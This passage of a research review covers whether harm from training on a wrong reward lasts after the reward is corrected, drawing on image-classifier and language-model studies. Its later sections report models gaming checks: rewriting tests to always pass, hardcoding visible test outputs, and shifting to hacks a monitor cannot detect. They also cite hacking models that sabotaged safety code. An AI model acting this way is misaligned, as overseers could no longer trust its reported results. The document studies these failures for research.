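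Each run needs its own value of B because, late in training, the distance to the ceiling shrinks as 1/C^B. Rad and colleagues' late-stage formulas correspond to B = 2 for a perfect checker and B = 1 for one that rejects some right answers. Suppose the noisy run has A = 0.9, B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000, and an analyst forces the control's B = 2 on it. A curve that passes through its scores at C = 1,000 and C = 4,000 then has a ceiling of 0.78 instead of 0.9, which makes a pure delay look like a plateau. The curve also misses the score at C = 2,000 by 0.03. *From Approximation to Emergence* advises looking for such systematic misses, which indicate that the formula is wrong.

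However, letting B vary makes the test less sensitive. Suppose the control's ceiling is 0.9 and the misspecified run's true ceiling is 0.7, with B = 1 and C_mid = 714. A curve with the wrong ceiling of 0.9 can match that run's scores at C = 500 and C = 2,000 if B is 0.71. At C = 4,000, the curve predicts 0.651, while the true score is 0.624. This error of 0.027 is barely larger than the 0.02 margin of Khatri and colleagues, although the ceilings differ by 0.2. At C = 10,000, the error is 0.077, which a good test should detect.

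Doubling the compute, the usual way to check a forecast, is therefore not enough for this purpose. A forecast can be accurate up to twice the compute and still barely constrain the ceiling. In this example, the experimenter would need to set aside scores up to about five times the fitted range. If that takes too much compute, a low fitted B is a useful warning, since a curve with a high ceiling may need a low B to look like a plateau. But a low B isn't proof, because a mixture of easy and hard questions also spreads out the climb and lowers B.

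Another check is whether the estimated ceiling moves as data are added or removed. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted the same kind of sigmoid to a system that sets itself practice problems, and found that the fits stayed stable when the last 10%, 20% or 30% of the data was removed. Randomly dropping half of the points changed the estimated ceiling by 1.1%. The paper still uses the fits to supplement long runs, because nobody can observe the true ceiling. If the estimated ceiling of a misspecified run keeps rising as the fit includes more data, the run has not gone far enough.

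The experimenter should also run the test on two clean controls with different random seeds, because a fit with separate ceilings will sometimes do better there by chance. The gaps that matter can be very small. When Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, the average score late in training was 0.890 with correct rewards, 0.884 with verdicts inverted for 10% of answer groups, and 0.870 at 30%. At 20%, the estimated loss was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.9 to a gain of 1.8. Some runs were still improving after the last test that all runs shared. Plesner and colleagues conclude that these curves do not show that the noisy runs will converge to the clean level. An error of 0.02 in each fitted ceiling would be larger than most of the differences they observed.

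### A rising curve cannot predict a collapse

When A is above R₀ and B is above zero, the sigmoid rises at every value of C. It therefore can't predict a decline in the second half of a run, however well it fits the first half. The log-linear law with a positive slope has the same limitation.

Khatri and colleagues saw several runs depart from their fitted curves. Their version of a standard GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as a growing share of its answers hit the length limit and were cut off. With their usual batch size, training typically broke down once 10% to 15% of answers were cut off, and performance did not recover without intervention. The share of cut-off answers was a warning sign that a smoothly rising score would not have provided.

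A wrong reward adds other ways for a forecast to fail. The fit assumes that the process behind the early scores continues, but a systematic error can change that process as the model learns to trigger the error. In the approximate-answer runs of Egashira and colleagues, the checker worked much better during the first 50 steps than it did later, so a curve fitted to those steps would not reflect the later training conditions. The late reversals described earlier would likewise make a forecast too optimistic, while a late jump like that of the puzzle-solving model of Sun and colleagues would make it too pessimistic.

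The choice of score can hide a collapse as well. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* fits its curve to the cumulative solve rate, the share of training problems that the system has solved at least once. This rate can't fall, even if the system can no longer solve those problems. Like the training reward, it could keep rising during a collapse, so the curve has to be fitted to the current held-out score instead.

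A forecast of the final score should state the conditions it depends on, such as a stable share of truncated answers and stable false positive and false negative rates in the checker. The experimenter can log these quantities alongside the score and discard the forecast if they shift. If the score departs from a curve that had predicted it well, the timing helps show when the training process changed, and a checkpoint saved just before that point preserves the model as it was.

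## Does the damage remain after the training signal is corrected?

A fitted ceiling can show where a run is heading while its reward stays wrong, but not what would happen after a correction. To find that out, the experimenter has to correct the reward partway through and keep training. This is the switch design:

1. Train several copies of a model on the faulty signal, each for a different length of time.
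2. Correct the signal and train every copy for the same further length, long enough for a clean control to level off.
3. Test all the copies on held-out data and compare them with the control.

If the final score is the same no matter when the reward was corrected, training on the wrong reward only delayed learning. Lower final scores after later corrections mean that it did damage that training on the corrected reward did not repair.

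The clearest examples come from image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures instead of rewards, so the faulty signal is a set of spoiled images or wrong labels. In reinforcement learning, changing the signal also changes how the agent explores, and so which data it collects. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) therefore used image classification for the controlled tests in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

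### Blurred images

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) asked whether artificial networks have critical periods, as animals do. Covering a kitten's eye early in life can permanently impair its sight, and biologists call the window in which this happens a critical period.

The researchers trained a network to sort photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, into ten classes. During the faulty phase, they shrank each image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a varying number of epochs (passes through the training data), they restored the sharp images and trained for 160 more. The control network trained only on sharp images, for 160 epochs. Because every run had the same amount of training on sharp images, time lost to the blurred phase cannot explain a gap in final accuracy.

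Runs that switched to sharp images early ended with an error close to the control's. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, up to three times the control's. Networks corrected late also had different first-layer weights, without the filters for fine detail that a normally trained network develops.

Other faults did less harm. Turning the images upside down or swapping the class names (labelling every cat a truck, for example) had almost no lasting effect, because upside-down images contain the same edges and textures, and the network can correct swapped names in its last layer. Replacing the images with random noise did some lasting harm, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur does more harm because it teaches the network that images have no fine structure, while noise teaches it nothing about images.

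In the main experiment, the later the fault was corrected, the longer it had lasted. To separate the effect of timing from that of duration, Achille and colleagues blurred the images for 40 epochs in every run but started the blur at different times. The harm was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly. A blur that began late did little or no harm. These epochs apply only to this set-up, and *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that the early work gave no systematic way to locate the critical period in other set-ups.

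Because of its learning-rate schedule, the main experiment by Achille and colleagues could not establish their conclusion that no amount of further training can overcome the damage.

### Equal epochs at unequal learning rates

The learning rate started at 0.05 and fell by 3% every epoch, so a network that got sharp images late learned from them at a much lower rate. The last column of the table shows the sum of the learning rate over the 160 clean epochs, compared with the control's.

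| Epochs of blur | Learning rate at correction | Total over the clean phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 0.050 | 100% |
| 40 | 0.015 | 30% |
| 60 | 0.008 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.002 | 4.8% |
| 140 | 0.0007 | 1.4% |

Training for longer would hardly have helped. Under this schedule, even an unlimited number of epochs after the 160th clean one would add less than 1% to the summed learning rate of the clean phase. A network could therefore stay damaged because the learning rate had become too small to change it much.

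Achille and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and repeated the experiment at a fixed learning rate. The critical period became longer, but late correction still led to a lower final score. They took this as evidence that the falling rate was not the cause, and it does show that the decline cannot be the whole explanation. But the fixed rate was also low, at 0.001, one fiftieth of the original starting value. Summed over 160 epochs, it comes to about a tenth of the control's total in the main experiment, roughly the same as the total a run corrected at epoch 77 received after correction.

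### Restarting the learning rate

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tried resetting the learning rate to its starting value when the images became sharp. The replication used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network that Achille and colleagues had also tested, with a starting rate of 0.1 and the same 3% decline.

Late correction again lowered the final accuracy when the learning rate was not restarted, but the restart almost eliminated the gap. Pawlak also tried a different faulty phase, in which the network saw only 1,000 (2%) of the training images. This did more harm than blurring when the learning rate kept falling, but the restart closed the gap completely.

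Restarting at a higher learning rate also gave higher final accuracy. Setting the rate to 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs, well below the scheduled rate at that point, widened the gap.

The restart also makes the comparison fairer. In the original design, a network corrected late differed from the control in both its weights and its learning rate during the clean phase. After a restart, both networks train for 160 clean epochs at the same learning rates and differ only in their starting weights, so any remaining gap must come from those weights.

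Pawlak's result and the fixed-rate check are compatible, because in both a network trained at a low rate did not recover. Together they qualify the claim by Achille and colleagues that the damage lasts. It lasts if the learning rate stays low, but most of it can be undone if the rate goes back up. The small gap that remained after blurring might be permanent, or a second restart might remove it. Even a complete recovery would save the developer no training time here, because it takes 160 epochs at the full schedule, the same as training a new network from scratch.

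An average score can also hide part of the damage. When Pawlak corrupted the images of only some classes, the errors were concentrated in those classes even if overall accuracy stayed high. Pawlak concludes that restarts help less with such partial faults, but the published error patterns only compare models with and without the fault, so they don't show how a restart affects these errors. If a wrong reward affected only one type of question, experimenters should likewise break down the held-out score by question type.

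Earlier work had pointed to the learning rate. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) extended an experiment from *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019), which had used a learning rate of 0.001. Berariu and colleagues trained networks on half of the images and then on all of them. With four different optimizers at constant learning rates, these networks ended up worse than networks trained on all the images from the start. Raising the rate tenfold for the second phase closed much of the gap. Berariu and colleagues suggest that a high rate keeps a network moving between possible solutions until it settles on one that works well for new images, and that a pretrained network settles too soon.

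Even a constant learning rate can fall in effect. As a network's weights grow, an update of the same size changes them by a smaller proportion. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025), the effective learning rate for plain gradient descent is

effective rate = η / ‖θ‖²,

where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights double in size, the effective rate drops to a quarter. (This is exact only for networks whose output stays the same when all the weights are scaled up or down.) Weight decay, which Achille and colleagues used, limits the growth, so their check may not have suffered from it, but a constant-rate experiment should record the size of the weights.

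Lyle and colleagues trained classifiers on 10%, 50% or 100% of the images for 70 epochs, then on all of them for another 70. When they raised the learning rate again for the second phase and kept the weights from growing, all three groups reached the same final accuracy. Raising the rate alone worked less well. This supports Pawlak's finding and suggests that a restart may fail only because the weights have grown too large for the higher learning rate to have much effect.

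Restarts are riskier in reinforcement learning. On Atari games, Lyle and colleagues found that repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate helped in some games but made training unstable in others. Results improved when they stopped the cycles after 40 million frames and kept the rate low afterward. A restart after a wrong reward could therefore repair or damage a policy. The clean control needs the same restart at the same step so that the experimenter can recognize harm caused by the restart itself.

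### Full marks in training, lower marks on the test

Igl and colleagues used a constant learning rate throughout. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers for 2,500 epochs, with faulty data in the first 1,000 and clean data in the last 1,500. They tried three faults:

- Noisy labels: random wrong labels, drawn again every epoch.
- Wrong labels: random wrong labels that stayed the same until they were corrected.
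- Partial data: a small share of the images at first, with more added every epoch.

Each fault shrank gradually and was gone by epoch 1,000. The final error rates, from the paper's appendix, were:

| First 1,000 epochs | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Noisy labels | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Partial data | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The networks previously trained on a faulty signal appeared to recover fully on the training images, but on new images they made between 2.0 and 8.6 percentage points more errors than networks without that history. The smallest gap is the least certain, because both figures behind it have a margin of 0.7 points. Wrong labels that stayed fixed did about twice as much harm as labels that changed every epoch. In the reward experiments, fixed wrong reference answers also did more harm than random flips,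 but those experiments never corrected the error.

The low training error helps explain why 1,500 clean epochs changed so little. A classifier learns mainly from images it gets wrong or is unsure about, and these networks misclassified only about 100 of the 50,000 training images. GRPO has the same problem when every answer in a group is right. The learning rate was also low, at 0.0003, and Igl and colleagues did not try raising it. Their experiment shows that the harm can survive a long clean phase even when the learning rate does not decay, but it does not show whether a restart would have removed the harm.

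Igl and colleagues ran a second experiment to look for the cause. They trained networks for 700 epochs with a fixed share of faulty data and then for 800 epochs on clean data. After the first phase, they also copied each network, froze all of the copy's layers except the last, and retrained that layer on clean data. The copy's accuracy measures how useful the network's features (the properties of images it had learned to detect) were for the real task.

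Features that gave only about 30% accuracy hardly affected the network's final performance, while features that gave about 60% lowered it markedly. Igl and colleagues' "legacy features" explanation is that later training replaces useless features but keeps building on those that work fairly well, even if better ones exist. This fits the finding that noise did less harm than blur. Some of the networks with the least useful first phase recovered best, which counts against a general loss of the ability to learn (plasticity loss) as the cause.

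If the same holds for rewards, a nearly correct reward could do more lasting harm than a nonsensical one, because the model would learn a passable method that the corrected reward would do little to change. Nobody has shown this for rewards, but the possibility is a reason to include mild errors as well as severe ones in a switch experiment.

### Copying the policy into a fresh network

Igl and colleagues also found a way to repair the damage using distillation, which means training one network to imitate another. They recorded a damaged classifier's predictions on the training images, then trained a new network on those predictions for 1,000 epochs without using the true labels. The new network did better on the test images than the damaged one and matched the accuracy of a network trained on clean data throughout.

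The student could outperform the teacher it copied because the damage was in the teacher's features, and the student copied only the teacher's predictions. Those predictions were right for about 99.8% of the training images, so the student learned from almost perfect labels. It also had not gone through the teacher's earlier faulty training.

With images, a developer could simply train a new network on the true labels. Reinforcement learning has no such labels, and a new agent would have to explore from the beginning. The method that Igl and colleagues propose, Iterated Relearning, avoids this by repeating a cycle:

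1. Train the current agent with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Create a student network with fresh random weights.
3. Train the student to imitate the agent on the data that the agent is now collecting.
4. Replace the agent with the student and continue.

The student minimizes

a · KL(teacher's policy ‖ student's policy) + b · (teacher's value − student's value)² + the usual reinforcement learning losses,

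where the value is a network's prediction of future reward. The weights a and b fall to zero during the copying, so the student starts by imitating and gradually comes to rely on the reward. (*AltNet* (2025) classes the idea as a form of reset, in which distillation carries the policy across.)

Igl and colleagues tested the method on six games from ProcGen, a benchmark that trains agents on one set of levels and tests them on others. The method raised the average test score. In one game, Climber, the test score improved but the training score did not, as expected if the method repaired the features. All of these agents were trained on correct rewards, and their data changed only because their behaviour improved during training, so the result is indirect evidence about reward errors.

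Distillation could still help locate the harm after a wrong reward. The experimenter would first correct the reward and train until performance on the training tasks recovered, because a student that copied the policy any earlier would also copy behaviour learned from the wrong reward. For a language model, a sensible student is the checkpoint from before the misspecified run, since a network with random weights would have to learn language again. If the student matched the clean control on held-out tasks and the teacher did not, the harm was in the teacher's weights and not in its behaviour on the training tasks.

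The clean control should be distilled in the same way. Igl and colleagues cite earlier work in which distilling a network into another with the same architecture improved test accuracy even when the data had never changed. Some of the student's gain could therefore be unrelated to the wrong reward.

### When more data helps and more passes do not

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found lasting harm in networks that only multiply matrices together, which are simple enough to describe with exact equations. They trained the networks at a constant learning rate of 0.2 to fill in the missing numbers in a 100-by-100 table. The networks trained first on a table made up of ten independent patterns, then for 30,000 more epochs on one made up of five.

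A long first phase left a three-layer network with higher error on the hidden entries when 2,000 of the 10,000 entries were visible, but not when 3,000 or 4,000 were. Many tables fit a small set of visible entries, and the network's earlier training affects which one it finds. More visible entries rule out the wrong tables, so the network reaches the right one wherever it started.

A corrective phase that repeats a small set of tasks may therefore fail even when one with new tasks would succeed. If a gap remains, the experimenter should try more varied data before calling the harm lasting. Igl and colleagues repeated the same images for 1,500 clean epochs, so their result does not show what effect new images would have had.

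A network's earlier training can also change it permanently without lowering its score. In *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026), speech recognition models trained on one language and then switched abruptly to another, as happens to children adopted from abroad. Plantinga and colleagues left out the usual decay of the learning rate because it could have locked in the effects of the first language. A model that switched from German to French ended with 93.6% accuracy at predicting the next piece of French text, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French for the same total number of steps.

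Yet German had left traces in the model's lowest layers, and they stopped fading after about 15,000 further steps. The model also relearned German 14% faster than a model with no earlier exposure learned it. German was not a faulty signal, and learning it probably taught the model things useful for French, so this is a mild test of recovery. Still, it shows that a lasting difference in the weights does not establish lasting harm, which by definition requires a gap in the held-out score.

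Experiments can also miss lasting harm. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, trained a network that received the two halves of each image through separate paths, and blurred one half at first. After 180 epochs of training on unblurred images, networks that had a long blur were less accurate, and their final units responded only to the half that had always been sharp. The paper reports that temporary faults can make networks one-sided in this way even when accuracy barely drops. A held-out test that a network can pass using either half alone would miss the problem.

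### From image labels to rewards

A wrong reward resembles a wrong label more than a blurred image, because the model still receives the whole question. In the two label experiments, swapping class names did almost no lasting harm, while random wrong labels raised the final test error by 4.4 points. This is probably because swapped names still group the images correctly, so the network learns useful features, whereas it can fit random labels only by memorizing individual images.

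This distinction does not carry over neatly to rewards. The closest counterpart to swapped names is a checker that reverses every verdict. Its rewards contain all the information about which answers are right, but they train the policy to stop giving those answers. A fault that hardly affects a classifier could therefore leave a policy unable to recover, because a policy that no longer writes any right answers learns nothing even from a corrected checker. A classifier, by contrast, receives the right label for every image as soon as the labels are corrected.

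In other respects, language models may be less vulnerable. The classifiers started from random weights, and the blur did the most harm while they were still forming their basic features. A language model has formed its basic features long before reinforcement learning begins. The networks in which Igl and colleagues found lasting errors had also seen the same images more than a thousand times, whereas many reinforcement learning runs use each question once or a few times.

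The switch design needs only small changes. Anything the experimenter resets at the switch, such as the learning rate, the optimizer's internal state or the reference model for a KL penalty, must also be reset in the control. A second control that starts its clean phase from the original checkpoint, on the same schedule, shows whether correcting the damaged model achieves anything that restarting from that checkpoint would not.

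## What happens to language models after a wrong reward is corrected?

No published study appears to have applied the full switch design, with its clean control, to a language model trained on a reward it can exploit. Researchers have mixed correct rewards with wrong ones, closed loopholes partway through training, and retrained models that had learned from bad examples instead of bad rewards. These experiments answer only part of the question, but they show that a model's ability and habits can recover to different degrees.

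### Lost ability and learned habits

Training on a wrong reward can make a model worse at the task and can also teach it a habit, such as rewriting the tests that check its code. The habit may continue after it is no longer rewarded, even if the model can still solve the problems without it. To measure ability, an experimenter closes the loophole, for example by making the test files read-only, and scores the model on held-out tasks under the true reward. The experimenter measures the habit by leaving the loophole open on held-out tasks and counting how often the model uses it.

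*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a programming task in which both the training reward and the true reward are easy to track. The model must combine several given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both the file containing its expression and the file containing the test that checks it. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, and the true reward depends on whether the expression solves the puzzle. An answer that passes the test without solving the puzzle counts as a hack.

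Results from Khalifa and colleagues show that a model can lose ability even when its hacking rate is low. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on example solutions, 1.2% of which were hacks, and then used reinforcement learning with the exploitable reward. The final model hacked 96.3% of the puzzles. Adding an instruction not to tamper with the test brought hacking below 20%, but the share of puzzles solved fell to zero with the stricter of two wordings and settled near 40% with the milder one. When they instead removed the hacks from the example solutions, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

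The true score can just as easily fail to reveal a habit. A model that rewrites the test only after failing to find a solution loses no true reward, because it would have failed those puzzles anyway. In one published transcript, the model tries several combinations without success and then replaces the test with one that always passes.

Even the hacking rate can depend on a model's ability as well as its tendency to hack. For other programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues report hacks as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests, so that a model too weak to pass any test doesn't look honest. If 10 of 100 answers are hacks and 30 are honest passes, the rate is 25%. If a corrective phase then raises the honest passes to 70 but the number of hacks stays at 10, the rate halves to 12.5%, although the model hacks as often as before. Experimenters should therefore also report hacks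 per attempt.

### A correct checker mixed in with a faulty one

In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty checkers with a correct one. Where the faulty checker alone had led to a plateau, using the correct checker once every 10 steps was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. Where it had led to a collapse, using the correct checker at that frequency only slowed the collapse a little, but using it once every 2 steps prevented the collapse.

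In most cases the models kept using the trigger. The false positive rate on steps scored by the faulty checker still rose to 1, because the models learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. A small share of correctly scored steps can work because, once every answer triggers the faulty checker, the faulty steps carry no learning signal and only the correct ones still change the model. A 500-step run with one correct step in ten has 50 correct steps.

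The correct steps don't discourage a harmless trigger. A correct checker gives two right answers the same reward, whether or not they begin with "Certainly". A model could therefore reach the clean control's ceiling and keep using the trigger indefinitely.

A harmful habit, such as rewriting a puzzle's test, can survive for a related reason. Under the true reward, rewriting the test and failing honestly both earn 0, so training does not discourage the hack on puzzles the model never solves. The model may unlearn the hack on easier puzzles, and this may carry over to the harder ones, but an experimenter should measure the hack separately on puzzles the model cannot solve.

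The correct and faulty steps alternate from the start, so the experiment shows how much correct feedback is needed to prevent damage while the fault continues. It doesn't test recovery after the fault is corrected. A model that collapses when one step in ten is correct might still recover if the next 500 steps were all correct.

The collapsed models' test scores suggest that such a recovery could begin slowly. With five attempts per question, the Qwen model rewarded for "python" found a right answer to only 2.2% of the questions. In a training step with 64 questions and four answers to each, it would therefore find a right answer to about one question, and with a correct checker it would learn nothing from the other 63. Before training, the same model would have found a right answer to about 35 of the 64. The collapsed OLMo model would find one to four or five. Both models could recover,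 since each success makes the next more likely, but accuracy could stay flat for a long time, and restarting from the original checkpoint might well be faster.

The one run that recovered after collapsing, a Qwen run, did so while its checker was still faulty, and its true reward ended below the clean level. The checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time. This likely allowed the recovery because, once nearly every answer contained the word, right answers always earned the reward and wrong ones earned it 80% of the time. The systematic error had in effect become a random one with J = 0.2, which in theory is enough for learning to resume. So at least in this run, the policy had kept enough ability to improve again from a weak signal.

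### Correcting the environment or the reward partway through

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) reports the closest published result to a true switch. It tests a method for patching loopholes in programming environments while training continues. In one experiment, the repair started from a checkpoint that hacked 88.3% of the time on the training tasks, and the rate fell to zero within two steps. But the first-attempt success rate on unseen tasks recovered only partially, and the model continued to exploit held-out software engineering tasks.

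Two updates are very few for a model to unlearn hacking when it had hacked almost nine times out of ten. Some of the drop in successful hacks may come from the patches, because a closed loophole can't be exploited however often the model tries. The held-out tasks are a better test of the habit, and the model kept hacking on them. Showing whether the shortfall in ability is lasting harm would require a longer repair phase, followed by a comparison with a model trained with the loopholes closed from the start.

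When the patches took effect 20 or 50 steps late, hacking on the training tasks stayed near zero because they still arrived before a sharp change at about step 72. This dependence on timing resembles that in the blurred-image experiments, though the causes may be quite different.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a gradual correction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A policy can overoptimize this network by finding answers that score well but that people wouldn't like. Iterated RLHF collects new preferences on the policy's latest answers, retrains the reward model and trains the policy again, so each round should correct some of the errors that the last policy exploited.

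They ran four rounds of 6,000 policy steps each on a small model with 410 million parameters, and used a much larger reward model in place of human judges. Each round could start from the original model, from the last round's policy, or from a mixture of two sets of weights:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous result,

where η sets how much of the previous round's training to keep. Starting again from the original model was robust, although it limited how far the policy could be optimized. The other starting points often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

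Too little training is an unlikely explanation for the failure, because by the end of the fourth round a policy that always continued from the previous one had trained for 24,000 steps, compared with 6,000 for one that had just restarted. But the retrained reward was still only a closer approximation of the true one, so its remaining errors may have caused some of the failure. The reward models also learned from different policies' answers, so the policies being compared may not have trained on equally good rewards. A cleaner test would use the true reward for every starting point.

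### Further training after bad examples

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) studies a fault in example answers rather than in a reward, which makes it easier to control what the model sees after the correction. Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to imitate equal parts ordinary chat and bad medical advice. This kind of training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to the bad examples.

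Epifano then trained copies of the affected model for another 107 steps, each on one of these sets of 1,712 examples:

- corrected answers to medical questions from the first phase
- correct answers to other medical questions
- ordinary chat

One measure was the share of misaligned answers to 56 general questions, each answered 20 times. A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and a coherent answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30. The other measure was the quality of answers to 200 held-out medical questions, judged against good reference answers. The table shows averages over three training seeds, and some of the quality scores are calculated from differences Epifano reports.

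| Model | Misaligned answers | Medical answer quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6% | 85.5 |
| After bad advice | 28.5% | about 22 |
| Then ordinary chat | 14.9% | about 60 |
| Then correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | 72.7 |
| Then corrected answers to the same questions | 2.4% | 75.0 |

Ordinary chat undid about 60% of the loss in medical quality but only half of the rise in misalignment. The corrected answers removed about 94% of the misalignment but restored about 83% of the quality. Reporting only one of these measures would give a misleading picture of how much damage was left.

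Misalignment was 12.5 percentage points lower after training on corrected answers than after training on chat, with a 95% interval from 5.8 to 19.2. Medical quality was 14.8 points higher, but with only three seeds the interval runs from 1.2 to 28.4, so the size of this advantage is very uncertain. Misalignment differed by only 0.1 points between the two sets of correct medical answers. The interval, from −1.5 to 1.3, was well inside the equivalence margin of 4.5 points that Epifano had fixed in advance. The model therefore did not need to see corrections of the exact mistakes it had learned. If the same is true of rewards, a corrective phase could use new tasks instead of the ones with wrong rewards.

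Chat probably helped less because the model was getting little of it wrong. Half of the first phase was already chat from the same source. At the start of the second phase, the training loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the example answers, was 0.63 on chat and 1.49 on the corrected answers. Reinforcement learning has the same problem when a corrective phase uses tasks on which the bad habit never appears.

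Models trained on the bad medical advice could still pick out right answers, despite their low medical scores. On multiple-choice medical exams, their overall accuracy stayed within one point of the original model's. But when a different judge rated their written answers, they scored between 36 and 40, compared with 93 for the original. Much of the damage therefore looks like a learned habit of writing bad answers rather than a loss of medical knowledge. An experimenter who relied on the exams would have missed both the damage and its repair.

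After training on the corrected answers, the model still scored 10.5 points below the original in medical quality. This could be lasting harm, or the second phase may have been too short, since it was only an eighth as long as the first. The corrected answers were also short, averaging about 68 tokens, and training an undamaged model on them might lower its score too. Training the original model on them for the same 107 steps would show how much of the gap comes from the earlier bad advice.

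Epifano also cites Rao and colleagues (2026), who found that apparently rapid repairs largely disappeared once response lengths were matched. Epifano's three sets had similar amounts of answer text, so response length is a less likely explanation for the repair here. Epifano did not test whether the repair would last through more training of other kinds.

### A habit that general tests miss

Epifano's separate experiment on reward hacking changed the examples before training, so it did not test how to repair a model that already hacks. The training mixture contained 605 demonstrations of gaming a scoring rule and 605 ordinary examples. On 150 held-out tasks that a model could game, the resulting models averaged 63.5 on a 100-point hacking scale, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Deleting a quarter of the demonstrations made no difference. Replacing that quarter with honest answers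 lowered the score by 21.0 points more than deletion did, just short of the 21.3 points Epifano had set as the threshold for a clear success.

This experiment is still useful for choosing a measure. The models hacked in 71% of their answers to the gameable tasks, but gave misaligned answers to the 56 general questions at most 1.4% of the time. Researchers using only the general questions would have found almost no sign of the hacking, even though the same questions had very clearly shown the effects of bad medical advice.

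In other experiments, hacking did spread beyond the original tasks. Khalifa and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that Claude models trained in ways that led them to hack coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. Researchers therefore need to test a corrected model both on tasks like those it learned to game and on unrelated ones.

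### When a habit depends on the prompt

A model can also appear cured because the test prompt differs from the training prompt. In one experiment, Khalifa and colleagues added a passage to every training prompt that described the loophole in the test file and how to use it. With the passage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked nearly 100% of the time. When the passage was missing at test time, they almost never did. (This method, called inoculation prompting, deliberately ties the bad behaviour to an instruction that the developer can later remove.)

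The weights were the same in both tests, and there had been no corrective training. If an experimenter had trained with the passage, corrected the reward, and then tested without the passage, the model would have seemed to recover completely even if the corrective phase had done nothing. The corrective phase needs the passage too, because without it the model would rarely hack. The true reward would then have almost no hacks to discourage, and the habit might return with the original wording.

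Some evidence of this comes from outside reinforcement learning. Epifano cites Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that harmless further training can remove misaligned answers to the standard questions, but prompts resembling the original training data still produce them. Epifano did not test the repaired models with such prompts, so their low misalignment rates may overstate how well the repair worked.

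The habit can also change form. Countdown-Code taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to override the test function. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, models trained this way more often wrote the expected outputs of the visible tests directly into their programs. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards, and a search for overridden test functions would have missed most of that rise.

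Khalifa and colleagues also tried penalizing hacks throughout reinforcement learning, after the model had seen the contaminated examples. With the largest penalty, the share of hacks on HumanEval was 15%, compared with 38%, but this was still five times the original rate. The penalty only partly corrected the reward, because a hack still earned 0.25 while an honest failure earned nothing. Hacking therefore remained the best option on a puzzle the model couldn't solve, so training on the true reward might have reduced hacking further.

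A partial correction can also teach a model to hack in ways that the experimenter cannot see. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), a monitor could detect some kinds of hack but not others. When the reward penalized only the detectable hacks, the models converged to a high rate of undetectable ones. An experimenter who measured hacking with the same monitor would have reported a recovery. The final test therefore needs to detect hacks with a method that was not used in the corrected reward, such as checking each answer against the original task.

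## What does the speed of recovery show?

Recovery time is the amount of training a model needs in the corrective phase, after the designer corrects the reward, to reach a set held-out score. It is informative only when compared with the time needed by a model that never trained on the wrong reward. A recovery time of 480 steps is slow if that model reaches the score in 100 steps, and fast if it needs 2,000. Even a slow recovery may not be due to the wrong reward, because any long period of earlier training can change how quickly a model learns afterwards.

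### Four runs

An experimenter can separate these effects with four runs that begin from the same weights:

- The corrective run trains on the wrong reward for a while and then on the true one.
- The fresh start trains only on the true reward, for as long as the corrective phase lasts.
- The clean control trains on the true reward for the full length of the corrective run, including the time that run spent on the wrong reward.
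- The sham run trains on a reward that carries no information about the answers, for as long as the wrong phase lasted, and then on the true reward.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Corrective run and clean control | The full cost of the wrong phase, including the training time it used up |
| Corrective run and fresh start | Whether it is better to continue from the current weights or to go back to the original ones |
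| Sham run and fresh start | The effect of earlier training as such |
| Corrective run and sham run | The effect of what the wrong reward taught |

No published experiment appears to include all four runs, so the evidence comes from studies that used some of them, mostly outside language models.

Experimenters often use a single run as both the fresh start and the clean control, measuring it at two points. If the wrong phase lasted 500 steps and the corrective phase has lasted 300, a clean run serves as the fresh start at step 300 and as the clean control at step 800. This works only if nothing else in training depends on the switch. If the experimenter restarts the learning rate when correcting the reward, the clean control needs the same restart at step 500, so it is no longer just a continuation of the fresh start. A single run also can't serve as both if the learning rate follows a schedule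 tied to the run's total length, or if the corrective phase uses new questions.

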